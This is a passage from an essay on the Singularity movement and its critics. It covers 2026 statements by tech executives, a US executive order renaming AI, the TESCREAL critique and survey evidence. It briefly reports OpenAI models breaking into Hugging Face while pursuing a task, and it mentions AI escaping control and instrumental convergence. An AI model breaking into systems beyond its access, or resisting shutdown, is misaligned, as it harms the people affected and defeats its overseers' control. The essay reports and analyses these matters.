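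In January, Musk said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). He was speaking on the podcast of Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University, and Musk's company xAI had just raised $20 billion. At the end of the month, AI agents were chatting with one another on a new social network called Moltbook, where one complained about its human and another claimed to have a sister. Musk responded, "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

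Electrek (2026) reports that Musk predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't. Executives who are raising money also have an obvious interest in suggesting that historical trends favor them. Both facts make their announcements weak evidence, though neither shows that they are wrong this time.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a stricter test. An AI would have to escape its developers' control, set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face that month met only part of this test, because they were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. The test is a sensible one for loss of control, but a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted would fail it, and most people would surely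 still call its arrival a Singularity.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) used a test closer to Good's intelligence explosion: whether AI can repeatedly build better successors with little human guidance. In August it could not, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the data centres. Several new companies were trying to change that. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to start Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine-learning research, starting by improving its own AI. Recursive Superintelligence, the AI researcher Richard Socher's company, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI, which Yudkowsky would have called seed AI in 2000.

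Whether someone uses the word "Singularity" is therefore a poor guide to what they do. Hassabis says humanity is in "the foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei prefers "the AI exponential", yet Anthropic says that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Altman says he has been waiting for the Singularity his whole life and expects it to be "hugely positive". He wants greater-than-human intelligence and works to create it, so he meets the main test set in 2000 better than a reader who merely agrees with Wood.

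### Alexandr Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, posted a warning that superintelligence was arriving. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, summarises his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever set themselves. On 21 November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof found with Claude.
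2. Most jobs need far less intellectual ability than that.
3. So intelligence is no longer what keeps AI from surpassing people in every field. What remains is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".
4. Those gaps have closed quickly before. Models began solving the hardest problems in a difficult school mathematics competition in December 2024, and within two years they were very good at programming and hacking.

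The argument is persuasive about work that a computer can check, such as whether a proof is correct or a program runs, because a model can practise on millions of examples. It is less persuasive about managing a hospital, where it may take years to see whether a decision was good and people disagree about what counts as good. "Experimentation" also includes very slow work, such as drug trials. A cleverer designer might need fewer trials, but a five-year trial would still take five years.

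Wang doubted that people could keep control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also criticised colleagues in the industry for the "lazy" belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to develop it safely. The safety-minded builder argument depends on this belief, and his criticism of it is striking because he runs a laboratory named after superintelligence.

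In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said that Meta would slow down or that a government should make it do so. Fithian proposed stopping the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiating a deal with China. Wang partly answered him in a later post, saying that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months. He added that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every company, including Meta, to devote "the vast majority" of its computing power to serving people and customers rather than to self-improving AI. That would be a real restraint if the companies agreed on a figure and let someone check it, but a company with enormous computing power could still do a great deal of work on self-improving AI with a tenth of it.

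### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers websites, letters and reports, but not laws or agencies' existing documents. The newspaper explains the change as an attempt to improve AI's image at a time when 71% of people in one American poll wanted stricter rules for it.

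Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* shows that the new term reuses the existing legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Spam filters and programs that suggest films fit this definition, though neither surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term. The wording could affect a bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. If Congress wrote the executive order's meaning into law and a ban relied on it, the ban would also cover spam filters. Lawmakers would presumably notice this, but they would still have to explain to voters why they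 were banning one kind of superintelligence while the government promoted another.

In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found that agencies had mostly complied by December, though not consistently. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects on its list had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would use the new term only for a model that had reached superintelligence or was close to it. Researchers have used "superintelligence" in roughly that way since Bostrom's book.

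### A religion with computers

Critics have compared belief in the Singularity to religion for about as long as the belief has existed. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the comparison in detail in a 2008 article and later in a book, for which he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life. He focused on popular writing by Kurzweil and by Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected people to copy their minds into machines. An essay from the Social Science Research Council builds on Geraci's article and describes a story in which technology frees the mind from an imperfect, mortal body and upheaval comes before paradise, as in many Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world.

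James Hughes, a sociologist who had helped run the World Transhumanist Association, studied millennialism, the belief that a radically better world is about to arrive. In 2008 he called the Singularity Institute's version messianic, because a small, devoted group hoped to build a godlike machine that would save humanity from other machines. He also thought most Singularitarians treated technological progress the way believers treat prophecy, as something that will happen whatever people choose to do.

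The charge of fatalism fits Kurzweil, who argued that progress had continued through wars and depressions, but not the Principles of 2000, which excluded anyone who thought that, for moral reasons, a Singularity had to come whatever people did. The charge of messianism fits the Institute much better, because its early supporters thought a handful of programmers might decide the fate of the world.

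Some Singularitarians made the comparison with religion easy. Fisher and Severini note that when an interviewer asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet". They also mention Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which an otherwise benevolent superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. Other writers have compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving could be infinite.

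But a belief can resemble a religion and still be true. A physicist who warned about nuclear war in 1955 also belonged to a small group with special knowledge, foresaw a catastrophe and hoped for lasting peace if people changed their ways, and the bombs were real. Finding out whether an AI could improve itself rapidly requires studying AI, and the beliefs of first-century Christians are not evidence either way.

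The comparison does tell us how much to learn from other people's conviction. Suppose that a story with a catastrophe and a paradise is so appealing that a community would come to believe it 80% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Someone who starts with a 20% probability and then hears that the community believes it should move only to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%

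The sincerity of a movement's members shouldn't persuade an outsider of much, and neither should the sincerity of sceptics who find it comforting to believe that nothing will change.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Since 2023, the best-known attack on the movement has focused on its intellectual origins. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the circles they now criticise. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build AGI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism is the hope that minds will merge with technology and spread through the universe. Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

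The genealogical argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the early 20th century, eugenicists tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the idea that humanity could transcend itself.
3. From the late 1980s, organised transhumanists, starting with the Extropians, pursued better humans through technology. Gebru and Torres regard this as part of a second wave of eugenics.
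4. The other ideologies in the bundle grew up in overlapping circles, with many of the same people.
5. People from those circles inspired, founded or paid for today's AGI companies.
6. The eugenicists' prejudices, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, therefore remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Its systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while its members talk about safety and benefiting humanity.

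The fourth and fifth steps have good support. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropians' mailing list. Thiel and Tallinn gave money to the Singularity Institute and to DeepMind, and Tallinn later led Anthropic's first large funding round. Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, however, has joked about being told that he is great friends with cosmists, when he has never met one.

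The last step does not follow from the others. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", helped to invent the statistics of correlation, but a hospital that uses correlation to study a drug doesn't inherit his views on race. Transhumanists have also mostly wanted people to choose improvements for themselves, whereas eugenicists had people sterilised by force. Showing that the old prejudices are widespread today would require evidence about current researchers, such as how they hire or which groups they test their products on. *The Guardian* found a self-described "liberal eugenicist" at a conference with links to three of the seven ideologies, but one guest is weak evidence about the others.

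Gebru and Torres could point instead to the habit of ranking minds by intelligence, which did survive. Under the Principles of 2000, members were to value intelligence above any ideology. People who think this way may find it easier to overlook someone whose intelligence they rate low. That charge would deserve an answer even without Huxley's writings.

Another objection is that the acronym puts opponents in one movement. Ozy Brennan complained in the magazine *Asterisk* that it treats very different philosophies as a monolith. Hughes, who had called the Singularity Institute messianic, also rejects the thesis. He and Eli Sennesh called it a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines contradictory ideas. The disagreements are large. MIRI wants a worldwide halt that could last decades, while effective accelerationists want to go as fast as possible. Many effective altruists mostly give money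 to fight malaria.

Ahmed et al. (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reply to part of this. They argue that fear of an apocalypse has not stopped people in the bundle from developing AGI, despite some temporary calls to stop, and that it drives them to develop it first. This describes the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic quite well, but not MIRI since about 2023. MIRI does still say that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. The bundle's members may therefore agree that superintelligence should eventually be built, but whether they want it in 2027 or 2127 makes a great practical difference.

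The philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that the thesis is highly polemical and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. DeepSeek also aims to build AGI, but it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund rather than the Extropians' mailing list. Profit, scientific curiosity and rivalry between states would probably have produced some AGI companies without any of the seven ideologies. But the ideologies do explain why several of the American companies began with safety as their stated purpose.

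Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their genealogy. They say engineers can test a system built for a particular job, because they know what it should do and where people will use it, but nobody can properly test an undefined system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to work on defined tasks. Anthropic's experience supports them, since its specialists often couldn't tell whether a general model had crossed a danger threshold. Aguirre reached a similar recommendation from inside the TESCREAL bundle, which suggests that people can accept the engineering argument without accepting the genealogy.

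Ahmed et al. also criticise the safety frameworks for covering what a company should do if a model becomes able to cause a catastrophe, but not the harms that Black people and other marginalised groups already suffer. The frameworks do leave these harms out. Under Anthropic's first policy, for example, a model that gave Black patients slightly worse medical advice would not have triggered any action. A company could answer that it has other rules for discrimination, but then it should publish those in as much detail as its safety framework.

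*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records a related complaint that the people who worry most about extinction are rich enough to be "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". This may well explain why some people care more about extinction than about biased software, but it doesn't make extinction less likely.

People can also use concern for lives to justify racing to build AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down leads to deaths and is therefore "a form of murder". In 2000, Yudkowsky cited the world's daily death toll as a reason to hurry. Neither argument includes the deaths that hurrying might cause.

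### Assumptions without the name

Fisher and Severini agree that the movement fell out of fashion, but they think its assumptions about history survived. They divide people who discuss AI's future into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who don't. They think the two sides disagree mainly about how technology has changed in the past, and that knowing how a neural network works does not settle that disagreement.

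The idea that progress will eventually become infinitely fast is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal output was doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, a deadline that passed a year ago. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so such a prediction requires each doubling to take less time than the last.

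Fisher and Severini's most original example is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and used expert surveys instead. But one survey had a response rate of 31%, and about 68% of its respondents came from conferences that its organisers had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that Singularitarian ideas came back into his argument through the respondents.

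When few people answer a survey, their views may differ widely from those of everyone asked. Suppose 60% of those who answered expected human-level AI by mid-century. The share among everyone asked could then be anywhere from 19%, if all the non-respondents disagreed, to 88%, if they all agreed.

They find the same assumptions, stated more openly, in Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" and in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman distances himself from the Singularitarians, but he too treats exponential progress in computer hardware as part of a general pattern that nobody can stop.

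This evidence consists of texts, and similarities between texts don't prove influence. Altman could have picked up his belief in exponential growth from Kurzweil, or from watching OpenAI's models improve as the company spent more on computers. The scaling laws of 2020 gave people a reason to expect progress, which the Singularitarians of 2000 didn't have. If Altman relied on those measurements, the resemblance to Kurzweil doesn't weaken his argument.

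Fisher and Severini also acknowledge the sceptics' mistakes. Theodore Modis, a physicist whose data Kurzweil used, argues that growth follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. An S-curve looks exponential at the beginning, so the forecaster still has to guess where growth will start to slow.

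They reduce the disagreement to whether new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles. Progress stagnates if obstacles arrive faster, and there is a Singularity if ideas outpace obstacles by a growing margin. The best evidence for obstacles is a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must grow by about 5.5% every year to keep progress steady. The number of human researchers can't grow that fast for long, but the number of AI researchers might.

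Studies of the people themselves are rarer. In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the AI safety community through its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another and lead newcomers to adopt the community's moral convictions and its ideas about what counts as knowledge. They did not survey members, so they can't say how many hold a given belief.

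Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will all try to stay switched on and gain resources. This idea is a central step in Bostrom's argument. The sample is small, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that most of these experts were worried without having learned the theory inherited from the Singularitarians. This is evidence against the movement's influence being the main reason for their worry.

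### When AGI stops looking remote

Several of these criticisms date from a time when AGI seemed far away. The abstract of *The TESCREAL bundle*, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, describes AGI as "an imagined system". DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* mocks chief executives for promising utopia "any day now". Talk of AGI was easier to dismiss in 2024 as a distraction from the harms of existing software.

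AI's progress has since tested some of the sceptical arguments that Fisher and Severini collected. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that where there is no good information about the desired outcome, a model learns mostly from what people do in similar situations, and so will not outperform them. Mathematics does provide that information, because a computer can check a proof. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was crediting its Astra model with solving or substantially advancing ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Results like these count against the broader idea that AI can only repeat what people have already done, though they don't refute Acemoglu's argument.

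The philosopher John Searle argued from 1980 that a program only manipulates symbols and understands nothing. No proof or benchmark can refute this, because Searle allowed that a program might behave exactly as if it understood. But that also means his argument is no reassurance, since a machine that understands nothing could still take over AI research or design a weapon.

Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up well so far. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, and companies, courts and hospitals still have to decide when to trust it. Axios points out that a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could therefore take much longer to change daily life. This is a reason to expect slow economic change, but it offers little reassurance about a system that escapes control, because such a system would not have to wait for institutions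 to adopt it.

The criticisms about power have become more urgent. If AGI is imaginary, a company's plan to build it mainly wastes money and attention, but if the company may succeed, it matters much more that nobody elected its directors and nobody outside can fully test its models. In November 2026 the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied to Wang, "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists", and denied that superintelligence was coming at all. The warning about technofascists does not depend on that forecast, because an authoritarian government could misuse the AI that already exists, though it could do far worse with superintelligence.
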